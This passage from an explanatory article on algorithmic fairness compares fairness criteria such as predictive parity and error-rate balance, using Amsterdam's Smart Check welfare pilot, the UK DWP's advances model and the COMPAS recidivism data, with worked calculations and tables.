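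That goes further than the theorems, which show that the gaps on certain sets of criteria cannot all be zero, but not that they cannot all shrink. Suppose the city had recognised more of the Dutch applications that merited investigation, raising the Dutch TPR to 0.60 and the Dutch FPR to 0.30. The gaps would have fallen from 0.18 to 0.14 in FPR, from 0.18 to 0.09 in selection rate and from 0.06 to 0.03 in PPV. The data might not allow such a model, but it is algebraically possible.

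Before the pilot, the City of Amsterdam stated in its public algorithm register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others and women more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, without being better at finding applications that merited investigation. The city ended the pilot that November and went back to caseworkers, whose decisions had also been biased against women and Dutch nationals, according to its earlier analysis.

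Part of the poor performance probably came from the difference in base rates. More than half of the training cases merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. If 7% of applications in each group had merited investigation, the original model's TPRs and FPRs would have produced PPVs of 0.09 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.11 for Dutch applicants. About nine in ten flags would have been wrong, and the PPV gap would have changed sign. The base rate does not explain why the city's chosen measure reversed direction, which Lighthouse Reports also found hard to account for.

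### Which criteria an auditor can check

Amsterdam could measure all six gaps because it had outcomes for applications that the model did not flag. Many organisations have no such outcomes.

| Criterion | Outcomes an auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | None |
| Predictive parity | Those of people predicted positive |
| Negative predictive parity | Those of people predicted negative |
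| Equal opportunity, predictive equality, accuracy equality | Those of everyone, or of a random sample from each prediction |

A lender sees repayment only from the people it approves. Garg and colleagues suggest that this is a practical reason to choose predictive parity, which requires only those people's outcomes. To compute the TPR, the lender would have to guess how many refused applicants would have repaid. In the original loan example, the lender knows that 28 of its 36 approved orange applicants repaid and that it refused 24 others. Depending on how many of those 24 would have repaid, the orange TPR lies between 28/52 = 0.54 and 1. The blue TPR lies between 8/36 = 0.22 and 1, so the lender cannot tell from its records which group has the higher TPR.

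Courts can face the opposite problem. If a judge detained everyone with a higher-risk label, an auditor could observe reoffending only among people with a low-risk label, and so could check negative predictive parity but not predictive parity. ProPublica could check both because many defendants with higher scores were free long enough to be arrested again.

An organisation can estimate the missing outcomes by acting against the prediction in a random sample of cases. Suppose a lender refuses 2,800 of 4,000 blue applicants, and 800 of the 1,200 it approves repay. It then lends to a random 140 of the 2,800, and 60 repay. Scaling this up to all 2,800 gives about 1,200 false negatives and a TPR of 800/2,000 = 0.40. The plausible range is roughly 0.36 to 0.45, which is precise enough to detect a large difference between groups.

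The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) takes such a sample but publishes little from it. DWP uses a model to pick out requests for advance benefit payments that may be fraudulent, and caseworkers then approve or refuse them. They also review a random sample of requests that the model considers low risk. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) gives ratios for only two of the six rates, the selection rate and the PPV:

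| Group and comparison group | Selection-rate ratio | PPV ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Non-UK and UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Ages 16–24 and 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Ages 55–65 and 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples and single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Claimants with and without a reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

For nationality, predictive parity nearly holds and statistical parity clearly fails. The two ratios also allow a comparison of the groups on a rate that DWP does not publish. The share of a group that the model wrongly flags is SR × (1 − PPV). Since PPV is no higher for non-UK nationals than for UK nationals, the wrongly flagged share of non-UK nationals must be at least 2.27 times that of UK nationals. Unless fraud is common in requests from UK nationals and rare in requests from non-UK nationals, the model also flags honest non-UK nationals at least about twice as often as honest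 UK nationals, so predictive equality fails too.

DWP judges a result good when both ratios are on the same side of 1, a test that matches none of the six criteria. It approves of the result for couples because both ratios are below 1. The model flags couples almost as often as single claimants, but a flag on a couple is only about a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single claimant. By predictive parity, this is the worst result in the table. DWP counts the results for nationality and for older claimants as inconsistent, and plans to retrain the model.

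Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* describes the model as "riddled with algorithmic bias". The IMA, which monitors how UK public bodies treat EU and EEA EFTA citizens with protected rights, closed its own inquiry without further action. According to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP had shown that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Excluding nationality from the inputs does not rule out a gap by nationality in the outputs, which the ratio of 2.27 describes. Amsterdam's model produced a large gap by nationality without using nationality as an input.

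### Arrests in place of crimes

ProPublica used new arrests to measure reoffending, so if police miss more reoffenders in one group than in the other, every criterion that uses outcomes may be distorted. An earlier Canadian study of another risk score, which ProPublica quotes, raised the possibility that bias in the justice system distorts the measurement of "true" recidivism.

As a rough test of how much this could matter, suppose that police arrested every black defendant who reoffended but missed a fifth of the white defendants who did, regardless of their COMPAS label. The true number of white reoffenders would then be 966/0.8, or about 1,208, and some white defendants counted as false positives would be true positives.

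| Gap, black minus white | From recorded arrests | If police missed a fifth of white reoffenders |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Selection rate | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| TPR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| FPR | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| PPV | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| NPV | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Northpointe's defence would fail, because higher-risk labels would be right for 74% of white defendants and 63% of black defendants. ProPublica's charge would be stronger. The base rates would also be nearly equal, so the impossibility theorem would no longer explain much of the FPR gap. No one knows the real share of missed reoffenders, but predictive parity is sensitive to it, because the recorded PPV is the true PPV multiplied by the chance that a flagged reoffender is arrested.

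The TPR stays the same in this example because police miss flagged and unflagged reoffenders equally often. If police instead arrest some innocent people regardless of their label, the FPR stays the same and the TPR is distorted. Both rates can be distorted if the label itself affects arrests. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which ProPublica quotes, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. Closer supervision could lead to more arrests among people with those scores, which would make the labels look more accurate than they were.

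Statistical parity is the only one of the six criteria that does not use recorded outcomes, so bias in those records cannot distort it. This makes it useful when an auditor distrusts the records.

In welfare cases, the recorded outcome is an official's judgement. Amsterdam admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, and it trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn any mistakes that investigators had made more often with one group. DWP counts a flag as correct if a caseworker refuses the payment. It does not tell caseworkers which requests the model flagged, so they cannot defer to the model, but they could still be stricter with one nationality. Suppose that 40% of flagged requests from UK nationals and 30% of those from non-UK nationals are actually fraudulent. If caseworkers wrongly refused one in seven of the honest flagged requests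 from non-UK nationals and made no other mistakes, they would refuse 40% of flagged requests in both groups, and predictive parity would appear to hold exactly.
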